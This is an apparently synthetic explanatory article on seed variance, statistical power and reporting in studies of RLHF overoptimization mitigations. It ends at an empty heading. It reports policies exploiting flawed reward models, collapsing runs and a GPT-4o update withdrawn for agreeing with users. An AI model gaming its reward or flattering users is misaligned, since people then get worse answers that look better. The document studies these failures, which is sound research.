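# Seed variance, statistical power and selective reporting in studies of RLHF mitigations

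## What a study of an RLHF mitigation compares

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to raise the second model's scores. Those scores only estimate what people want, so after enough training the language model often produces responses that score higher but are no better, or are worse. This is called overoptimization, and a mitigation is any change to the procedure meant to reduce it.

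A paper that proposes a mitigation usually compares models trained with it to models trained without it. But two training runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) can also produce different results, so some gap between the two groups would appear even if the mitigation did nothing. Whether a gap is evidence that the mitigation had an effect depends on what the study measured and how much its training runs vary.

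### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the three-step version of RLHF used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following variant of GPT-3.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 in the training set), and the language model learns to imitate those answers. The result is the starting policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that produces the responses.

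In the second step labelers rank several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from the rankings. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, who reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, spell out how. They copy the fine-tuned model and add a randomly initialized layer, the head, that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, training minimizes

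$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability that a labeler prefers $y_c$. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

The third step optimizes the policy. It samples responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes many small updates that raise the score. The quantity that PPO maximizes is not the raw score but

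$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the starting one. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The usual outcome measure is a win rate. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-size GPT-3 model 85% of the time. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and counted how often it preferred a policy's summary to one written by a person.

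### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that an overoptimized policy does improve at its training task, even on held-out prompts. But that task is to get a high score from the reward model, and higher scores no longer bring the policy closer to the goal. His example from production is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model agreed with nearly anything users told it. Its results on offline benchmarks and in A/B tests had looked good.

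Measuring the effect requires many judgements of true quality at many points in training, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated the humans instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, the gold reward, as true quality. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They trained the policy only against one of these smaller models, whose score is the proxy reward. Because the gold model is inexpensive to query, they could score the policy on both scales throughout training.

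The resulting curve is the standard picture of overoptimization. With distance from the starting policy on the horizontal axis, the proxy reward keeps climbing. The gold reward climbs with it for a while, flattens, and then falls. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

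in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above) and the starting policy scores zero. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$. The whole gain is gone at $e\,d^*$, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. That last figure is arithmetic on the fitted formula and not a measurement, and the formula itself fails close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

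If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise. The gold reward would then rise by less than the proxy score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the region that the reward model's training data covered. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would score longer answers higher, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps anyone.

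Later work has found the same shape in other settings. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a smaller policy and openly available models, and its gold scores after one round of RLHF turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

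Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still used the simulated set-up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They paired a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and varied the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Both sides of a mitigation study therefore need the same amount of preference data, or the data will account for part of the difference between them. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and trained no policy with PPO, so they provide little evidence of how PPO runs vary.

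The simulation leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. They add that results might not carry over to real labelers because reward models tend to resemble one another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made the set-up a little more realistic by also training proxies on data with 25% of the labels flipped, since human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time.

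### What the mitigations change

Four mitigations come up again and again, and each alters the pipeline at a different point.

- A KL penalty subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting policy. It is already part of the standard objective, so the "mitigation" is usually a larger coefficient.
- A reward-model ensemble replaces one reward model with several, trained on the same data with different seeds, and combines their scores: the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.
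- Weight averaging, which Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed, also trains several reward models but averages their parameters into a single model, so that scoring a response costs no more than before.
- A constrained objective stops the policy from pushing a reward model's score past the point where the score is still a useful guide, with weights that adjust themselves during training; this is the proposal of Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

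Each of these mitigations has its own settings, so a study of one compares one tuned procedure with another. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which used two of them as baselines, had to set the ensemble at five reward models and the weight average at six, and choose the disagreement penalty from three candidate values. The constrained objective can only be set once the end of the useful range is known. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) located that point for its own comparison by first training policies with no KL penalty and plotting their scores against a gold model.

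The two procedures also produce whole curves, so researchers have to choose which values to compare. They might use the gold reward after a fixed number of training steps, the highest gold reward during training, or the gold reward at equal KL divergence. This choice can change the conclusion. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward attainable at any given KL divergence; it only made the policy settle earlier, much as early stopping would. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to other training settings. With such a penalty, a comparison of final scores after long training could show a clear improvement, while a comparison at equal KL would show no effect. Researchers therefore have to choose the measure before they can ask how noisy it is.

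### Runs, arms and spread

A run is one complete training with its own random seed. An arm is one of the configurations being compared, such as the baseline or the mitigation, and may contain one or more runs. The claim that a mitigation works means that the configuration with the mitigation has a higher average final score across possible runs. A single run from each arm supports only the much narrower claim that one trained model scored higher than the other.

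The seed standard deviation measures how much the final scores of one arm vary from run to run. If the scores are normally distributed, about two thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the arm's average. Evaluation noise, by contrast, is the uncertainty in scoring one fixed model on a limited number of prompts. Using more prompts reduces evaluation noise but not the variation between models trained with different seeds.

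The standard error describes the uncertainty of an average. For $n$ independent runs it is the seed standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so with four runs it is half the standard deviation. Error bars in plots of RLHF results sometimes show one and sometimes the other. Wolf and colleagues did eight runs for nearly all of their configurations, and describe three as the number commonly reported. They show standard deviations in some figures and standard errors in another. With eight runs, a standard deviation bar is 2.8 times as long as a standard error bar for the same data.

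### An example: 62% against 60%

In this hypothetical example, a team trains one policy with a new mitigation and one without, and a judge compares each policy's responses with the same reference answers. The policy with the mitigation wins 62% of its comparisons, and the baseline wins 60%. Assume that the standard deviation across seeds is 2 percentage points in both arms, that final scores follow a normal distribution, and that the team used enough prompts to make evaluation noise negligible.

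Now suppose that the mitigation is useless, so that both runs are draws from the same distribution. Variances of independent quantities add, which gives the difference between the two runs a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83 \text{ points}.$$

The observed gain of 2 points is $2/2.83 \approx 0.71$ standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least that much with probability

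$$P(Z \ge 0.71) \approx 0.24.$$

So a mitigation that does nothing would show a gain of 2 points or more in about 24% of such studies, or nearly one in four. (In another 24% it would appear to do harm by the same margin, though a team is less likely to write that paper.)

A false positive is a study that reports an effect where none exists. If the team announces an improvement whenever the measured gain reaches 2 points, its false positive rate is that 24%. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Under the same rule, a mitigation with a true benefit of exactly 2 points would reach the threshold half the time, so the power is 50%. The rule therefore does a poor job of separating good mitigations from useless ones. The 2-point result is also weak evidence, because it is only about 1.3 times as probable under a true gain of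 2 points as under no gain.

A stricter rule produces fewer false positives but misses more true gains. The usual convention allows false positives in 5% of studies, counting apparent gains and apparent losses together. With one run per arm, the difference would then have to exceed $1.96 \times 2.83 \approx 5.5$ points, and a study would detect a true gain of 2 points only about one time in ten. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Here it is about 7.9 points, four times the gain that the team observed.

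These calculations depend entirely on the assumed 2 points. Real runs do differ, but the team could not have estimated by how much from its own data, because one run per arm cannot show how much runs within an arm vary. It would have to do more runs or use an estimate from someone who had.

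## Where the randomness in an RLHF run comes from

A team repeating its runs has to decide how much of the pipeline to repeat. It could redo only the policy training with a new seed, or also train a new reward model each time, or collect new preference data as well. If it repeats more of the pipeline, more things can differ between runs, so the seed standard deviation is likely to be larger.

| Stage | What can differ between runs | What removes the difference |
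|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights; sample and order of the text | Starting from one pretrained model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Order of the examples | Starting from one fine-tuned policy |
| Preference data | Prompts, response pairs, labelers | Using one dataset |
| Reward model training | Initial values of the head; order of the comparisons | Using one trained reward model |
| Policy training | Order of the prompts; sampled responses; initial values of any added weights | Fixing the seed, in part |
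| Computation | Order of additions, number format, hardware, library versions | Identical machines and deterministic code, in part |
| Evaluation | Prompts, sampled responses, the judge's verdicts | Fixed prompts and a frozen judge, in part |

If a team downloads one pretrained model and one preference dataset and uses them for every run, the choice of model and dataset adds no variation between runs, but all the results still depend on it. Repeating the later stages cannot show how much the results would change with a different model or dataset.

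Setting a seed also does not guarantee a repeatable run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical function that seeds the random number generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch. It can also turn on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms, but according to a comment in the code, this option may not cover every operation. Some studies do not fix the seed at all. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) fine-tuned language models as tutors with LoRA, which trains a small adapter of added matrices instead of the whole model. The adapter started from random values under an unfixed seed, and each condition got one run, so small differences between conditions could reflect the starting values. The main finding was a collapse in 100% of cases at every adapter size, which is far too large an effect for the starting values to matter.

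### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much a reward model depends on its seeds. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Within a size, the five models differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times per task, changing the seed but not the training data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

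The 25 reward models scored nearly the same on the usual test. The XL models for TL;DR picked the response that people preferred in 71.4% of held-out comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation did not exceed 1.2 points for any task or model size.

The differences appeared when the researchers used the reward models to select responses. In best-of-16 selection, the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the response that the reward model scores highest is selected. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two reward models selected the same response. Random selection would give about 6%.

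| Task and size | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 45% | 70% |
| TL;DR, large | 39% | 65% |
| TL;DR, XL | 40% | 57% |
| Helpfulness, base | 41% | 62% |
| Helpfulness, large | 41% | 58% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 44% | 55% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best response more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Increasing model size did little to reduce this disagreement. Among reward models from the same pretraining run, agreement fell as size increased, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more for larger models.

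Reward models can be equally accurate and still disagree often, because accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, on pairs that resemble the training data. Selecting the best of 16 depends on the highest scores, where each reward model's errors have the most influence. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since the top two candidates may be equally good, so these percentages do not directly measure how much final quality varies.

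In best-of-64 selection on TL;DR, an XL reward model scored the response it selected 2.21 points above an average response. Reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same response only 1.68 points above average, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that made the selection. Reward models that shared its pretraining run scored the response 1.96 points above average, so they are a more lenient check.

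Reward models also disagreed more as RLHF went on. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged most under a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs. Overoptimization also appears during long training under a weak penalty, so mitigation studies work where the choice of reward model matters most. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier workshop paper by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, reported that the reward model's pretraining seed heavily influenced the final policies.

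These experiments kept the preference data fixed. To show the effect of the data sample, Eisenstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then trained a policy against one and evaluated it with the other. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Later work found that reward models disagreed even when only their heads could differ. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, partly trained one 2-billion-parameter reward model, attached nine more heads, froze everything below the heads and trained all ten on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. On each of four test sets, the median variance of a response's score across the ten heads was above 3, which is a standard deviation above about 1.7. The gap between the scores of the accepted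 and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the disagreement was not just a constant offset, which would be harmless.

When the body is frozen, the training loss is convex in the head's weights, so heads trained to completion should give nearly the same gaps. The remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from stopping early, which is normal practice. Banerjee and Gopalan note that reward model training typically makes only one or two passes over the data to avoid overfitting.

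### How policy training amplifies small differences

During policy training, the policy generates its own training data, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples. Suppose two runs are identical until one sampled token differs. The rest of that response then differs too, so it probably receives a different score, and the weight update is also different. The two policies now assign slightly different probabilities to every token in later responses, so more tokens differ in the next batch and the next updates differ by more.

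The initial difference can be tiny. Suppose a numerical discrepancy changes one sampled token in 100,000. A batch of 512 responses with 200 tokens each contains 102,400 tokens, so two runs with the same seed would have a 64% chance of producing different text in the first batch, and a chance above 99% within five batches. This limits what a team gains by giving both arms the same seed, because the arms stop sharing random events soon after training starts.

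Chance discoveries can reinforce themselves in the same way. If a policy happens to sample a style that the reward model overrates, training makes the policy sample that style more often, which leads to further reinforcement. In the assistant task, Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF raised the share of answers formatted as lists to roughly 50% for three of the five reward models they compared, against about 8% in the preference data. Each policy had its own reward model and its own training run, so either could explain why those three differed from the other two.

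Runs that produce different text can still reach similar scores. *LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a component that steers a frozen language model in question answering. Three runs with different seeds for the grouping and order of the training questions reached average scores of 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, a standard deviation of 0.0054. A repeat of the run that had scored 0.5343, using the same training file, scored 0.5333. One repeat is weak evidence, and this was not RLHF, but the grouping and order of the questions seem to have affected the score much more than whatever differs between two runs with the same seed.

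### Numerical nondeterminism

Two such runs differ mostly in rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ evaluates to 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ evaluates to 0.1. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many prompts it is processing at once.

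According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same prompt can get different outputs on different occasions because a server's batch size depends on how many other requests arrive. The same batch gives the same result every time, so the lab rejects, for text generation, the common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. Training is less predictable because the gradient computation in FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of the attention step, often adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list further causes, including the number of GPUs that share a layer, the GPU model, and differences between software frameworks in how they compute the same function.

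In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much hardware and batch size change the accuracy of finished models. They turned sampling off, so the models always chose the most probable token, and tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the 16-bit number format used in most language model training, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a 500-problem test, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, it was close to zero on both.

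Near-ties between tokens cause most of this variation. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. All the text after that word could then differ. RLHF normally samples from the probabilities instead of taking the top token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues for measuring nondeterminism as a shift in the probabilities, because such shifts may affect sampled text too.

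For speed, most reinforcement learning systems generate responses with one program and compute the updates with another. The two programs use the same weights but round differently, so the update is computed for a slightly different policy from the one that generated the responses. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that this mismatch grew with response length. In every algorithm whose training collapsed, the mismatch also grew before the collapse.

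The main test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. In BF16, GRPO (a simpler relative of PPO) peaked at 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another, and then deteriorated. Switching to FP16, which also uses 16 bits but assigns more of them to precision, kept training stable and raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

The mismatch's effect on final results in general is less clear. *Relax* (2026) made the same switch on a 4-billion-parameter model. The average gap between the two programs' log-probabilities fell from 0.0122 to 0.0016 and training improved faster at first, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. Both experiments used GRPO rather than the PPO set-up of the standard RLHF studies. Qi and colleagues also allowed contexts of 8,000 tokens, whereas the TL;DR policies of Eisenstein and colleagues generated at most 128. The effect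 is probably smaller in RLHF with short responses. It could still bias a comparison, because a mitigation that shortens responses would reduce the mismatch and might look more stable for that reason alone.

Yuan and colleagues proposed reducing this randomness by storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 bits. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) showed that this makes differences rare but does not eliminate them. Results from two GPU models still differed in all seven matrix multiplications the researchers tested. Their own code fixes the order of additions and produced bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of GPU. The code covers only the matrix multiplications used in generating text, so the randomness of training remains.

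### Noise in the evaluation

Rounding also affects the scoring of a finished model. The software for RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels in a preference dataset. Lambert's *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* (Interconnects) describes a user who tested one 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the batch size. The model scored 0.429 at batch size 1, 0.476 at 2 and 0.480 at 3. On a test set of 985 comparisons, that range amounts to a net change of about 50 verdicts.

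Most of that variation came from the setup rather than from rounding. The user had chosen the wrong chat template (the markers that tell a model who is speaking), and there were problems with how the software shortened long inputs and padded short ones. With the right template and changes to both, the score stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 across four batch sizes. A stronger reward model's score still moved from 0.764 to 0.776. Lambert concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results of this kind. The weak model was especially sensitive because its average scores for preferred and rejected responses were only 0.16 apart, with a spread of about 3.5 within each group, so small changes could reverse which response scored higher in many pairs.

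When the judge is a commercial model, the team does not control the computation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists batching, silent model updates and changes to the provider's code as reasons identical calls return different answers. Its researchers ran the methods they were comparing on the same day and requested a fixed model version where the provider offered one. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the noise in their own judge, a large Google model, by showing it each pair of responses in both orders, sampling eight verdicts per order and taking the majority.

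Running both arms at the same time matters because some changes are not random. Cooper and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, outputs that should have matched across GPUs diverged on up to 37.6% of prompts. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises anyone who cannot reproduce a single-seed result to suspect a changed library or script before blaming the seed. If a team evaluates its baseline in March and its mitigation in June, a change of this kind affects only one arm and looks like an effect of the mitigation, however many seeds the team runs.

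### Adding up the variance

To see what repetition achieves, suppose that a team trains $R$ reward models for one arm, does $P$ policy runs on each, and scores $m$ responses from every finished policy. The score of response $k$ from policy $j$ on reward model $i$ is

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the arm's true average, $a_i$ is the shift due to the reward model, $b_{ij}$ the further shift due to the policy run, and $e_{ijk}$ the deviation of a single scored response. If these are independent, with standard deviations $s_{\text{RM}}$, $s_{\text{policy}}$ and $s_{\text{eval}}$, the variance of the arm's measured mean is

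$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{s_{\text{RM}}^2}{R} + \frac{s_{\text{policy}}^2}{RP} + \frac{s_{\text{eval}}^2}{RPm}.$$

Each term is a variance divided by the number of independent draws from that source. There are $R$ reward models, $RP$ policy runs and $RPm$ scored responses. Scoring more responses shrinks only the evaluation term. Increasing $P$, the number of policy runs per reward model, shrinks the policy and evaluation terms but not the reward-model term, because all the policies trained on one reward model share the same shift $a_i$ and averaging them doesn't remove it.

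The earlier example assumed a seed standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose that this consists of 1.6 points from the reward model and 1.2 from the policy run (the squares, 2.56 and 1.44, add up to 4). A single win or loss has a standard deviation of about 49 points when the win rate is 60%, so 2,400 scored responses per policy contribute a variance of about 1. With one reward model and eight policy runs, the variance of the mean is

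$$2.56 + \frac{1.44}{8} + \frac{1}{8} \approx 2.87,$$

which is a standard error of 1.7 points. Even an unlimited number of policy runs would not bring it below 1.6. With eight reward models and one policy run on each, the standard error is 0.8 points for the same number of policy runs, though the team has to pay for seven more reward models. How best to divide a budget between the two depends on these costs and on the real sizes of the terms.

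The design with one reward model also makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. A standard error calculated from the eight scores would be about 0.55 points, a third of the true value, because a shift that all eight policies share does not affect the spread between them. The advice in *What Broke & Why* that a single seed is defensible when the variation within the trial is small enough has the same problem, because variation between prompts within one trial reflects only the evaluation term and not the other two.

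Estimating the terms separately requires at least two reward models, with at least two policy runs on each. The variance between policies on the same reward model estimates $s_{\text{policy}}^2 + s_{\text{eval}}^2/m$. The variance between the reward models' averages estimates $s_{\text{RM}}^2$ plus that first variance divided by $P$, so subtraction gives the reward-model term. Banerjee and Gopalan used this design, with ten reward models and four PPO runs on each, but they pooled the 40 policies into one distribution and did not separate the two sources.

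Real studies often break the formula's assumptions. Runs usually share one set of evaluation prompts, so if those prompts are easy, every run scores higher. That part of the evaluation variance is divided by the number of prompts alone, although much of it cancels when both arms answer the same prompts. Reward models that all start from one pretrained model also share its peculiarities, so $s_{\text{RM}}$ covers only variation from the fine-tuning seeds. If the mitigation is an ensemble of five reward models, $R$ counts independently trained ensembles, so one ensemble gives $R = 1$.

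## How much repeated runs have been found to differ

The example of 62% against 60% assumed a seed standard deviation of 2 points. Few RLHF studies have measured it, and those that have suggest that 2 points is too low. In one, win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which of five reward models the policy trained against. In another, half the runs at the smallest model size collapsed.

Researchers have also repeated reinforcement learning runs on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems and programming tests. These runs don't use a learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, so the variation between them may not carry over to RLHF.

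### RLHF with a learned reward model

| Study | Method | Policy size | Runs | Spread across runs | Effect claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | PPO | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 4 per size | Two 1B runs ended below a 20% win rate | Win rate rises with size, to nearly 80% for the best 6.9B model |
| Wolf and colleagues | PPO, four rounds | 410M | 8 per arm (4 in one arm) | Some seeds overoptimized strongly and did not recover | Gold reward stays positive at high KL, where a single round turns it negative |
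| Coste and colleagues | PPO | 1.4B | 5 reward models, averaged over 3 PPO seeds | Standard deviation of 3.1–3.7 points of win rate | Ensemble with a disagreement penalty wins 59–63% against single reward models |
| Coste and colleagues | Best-of-12,500 | 1.4B | 5 reward models | Standard deviation of 0.8–1.4 points of win rate | The same ensemble wins 57–74% |

Huang and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO with each new seed, so the spread in their results includes variation from every stage after pretraining. Two of the four PPO runs at 1B ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policies wrote long strings of words with no spaces. These two runs scored higher than the others on the quantity that PPO maximizes, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty,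 so choosing among the four by their training curves would have selected a failed run.

A standard deviation describes results like these poorly. If two failed runs scored 15% and two successful runs scored 55%, the mean of 35% would not be close to any run's score, and the standard deviation of 23 points would mostly reflect how many runs had failed. Reporting the failure rate separately from the spread among successful runs is more informative.

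The usual checks don't seem to show in advance which reward models will cause trouble. The four 1B reward models were correct on 62.8% of validation comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet half the policies collapsed. When Coste and colleagues optimized five 44-million-parameter reward models separately, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Both results are consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that equally accurate reward models often disagreed.

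Reward models also differ in the scale of their scores, which accuracy does not measure. Across the validation responses, the scores of a 2.8B reward model had a standard deviation of 1.36 on average, and this figure varied by 0.21, or 15%, from seed to seed. Because every run used the same KL coefficient of 0.05, these differences in scale made the effective penalty slightly different between runs. A reward model whose scores are 15% more spread out gives 15% more reward for the same improvement, which has the same effect as making the KL penalty about 13% weaker. This probably did not cause the collapses, since the scale varied by only 5% among the 1B reward models.

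Coste and colleagues came closest to directly measuring the quantity that the example assumed. They compared the ensemble's policy with five baseline policies, each using a different single reward model, and reported the standard deviation of the win rate across the five comparisons. Because the ensemble's policy stayed the same, this shows how much the baseline arm varies when only its reward model changes. Under PPO, the standard deviation was 3.1 to 3.7 points. Each figure is an average over three PPO seeds, so single runs would vary more.

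When the same reward models selected the best of 12,500 responses, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 1.4 points. PPO therefore made the differences between reward models about three times as large, which is consistent with policy training amplifying small differences. Best-of-$n$ selection also stays much closer to the starting policy. Its KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 8.4 for 12,500 responses, while the PPO curves extend to 150.

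If the standard deviation were 3.4 points instead of 2, a mitigation with no effect would show a gain of at least 2 points in 34% of one-run comparisons, up from 24%. The minimum detectable effect with one run per arm would rise from 7.9 points to about 13.5.

Wolf and colleagues studied how a bad round affects later training in iterated RLHF, in which each round collects new preferences on the latest policy's responses, trains a new reward model and optimizes the policy again. When every round restarted from the original fine-tuned policy, the effects of a bad round did not carry over to the next policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

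Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. The average across eight seeds improved from round to round, but the strongly overoptimized seeds still did not recover. They plot every seed as well as the average, because the average alone would have hidden the seeds that did not recover.

Their main plots also need careful reading because they group all measurements by KL divergence and show the mean and standard deviation within each group. A run that stays close to its starting policy contributes nothing at high KL, so the right-hand end of a curve describes only the runs that drifted that far. If a mitigation kept most runs at low KL, that end of its curve would show only the few seeds that still drifted far.

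### Preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs rather than data the policy generates during training, so small differences between runs have less chance to grow. Repeated runs should therefore differ less than under PPO, but there is little published evidence on this.

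Huang and colleagues trained DPO models at all three sizes with four seeds each, in the same data order as their reward models. A DPO policy implies a score for every response, equal to the KL coefficient times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting policy's. These scores agreed with human preferences less often than the ordinary reward models did, at every size and in every seed. If the two methods were equally good, all twelve comparisons would point the same way only once in 2,048 times, so the result is convincing even without an estimate of the spread. However, the comparison measures only accuracy, which also barely varied between reward model seeds, and not the quality of generated text.

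Two 2026 papers report effects of DPO across many configurations, which gives some indirect information about noise. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn another language model's internal activations into text, and a separate model then answered questions using only that text. They claim to beat the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 points on questions about the gist and 9.3 points on questions about details.

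One round of DPO raised the overall score in all six tested combinations of source model and decoder (the model that writes the text). The gains ranged from 5.0 to 9.2 points, with a mean of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 1.8. That standard deviation reflects both seed noise and real differences between the combinations. Unless the two happened to cancel, seed noise in the gain was probably not much larger than 1.8 points.

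Only some of the comparisons look solid against this spread. When each source model decoded its own activations, one round of DPO beat the strongest earlier method by 1.9 points for Llama and 0.7 points for Mistral, which could easily be noise. After four or five rounds, the best decoders led by 13.2 and 12.2 points. But a large gain that repeats is not always a gain in quality. The model that judged the answers also supplied the rewards for DPO, and in the best Llama configuration the share of outputs with heavy repetition rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, a problem that more seeds would not have revealed.

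Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of two demographic groups. The mixture ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The bands on one of their plots show the standard deviation across models and training methods, not seeds. However, the effects were very large. Among one model's answers that matched either party, the share that agreed with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 after supervised fine-tuning on different mixtures.

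The grid of mixtures also provides a rough check on noise. Liu and colleagues took eleven of these fine-tuned models and fine-tuned each again on every mixture. For all eleven, agreement crossed one half when the second mixture was between 40% and 60%. If the seed had changed agreement much, the crossing points would probably have been more scattered.

They also found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed a model's earlier preference, while DPO on the same data left models close to where they had started. Sequences that combined DPO with GRPO kept even more of the earlier preference. These differences between models were deliberate, not caused by the seed. If seed differences behave the same way, DPO will not remove the variation that supervised fine-tuning introduces, and a team that starts every DPO run from a single fine-tuned model will never see that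 variation.

### Checked and random rewards

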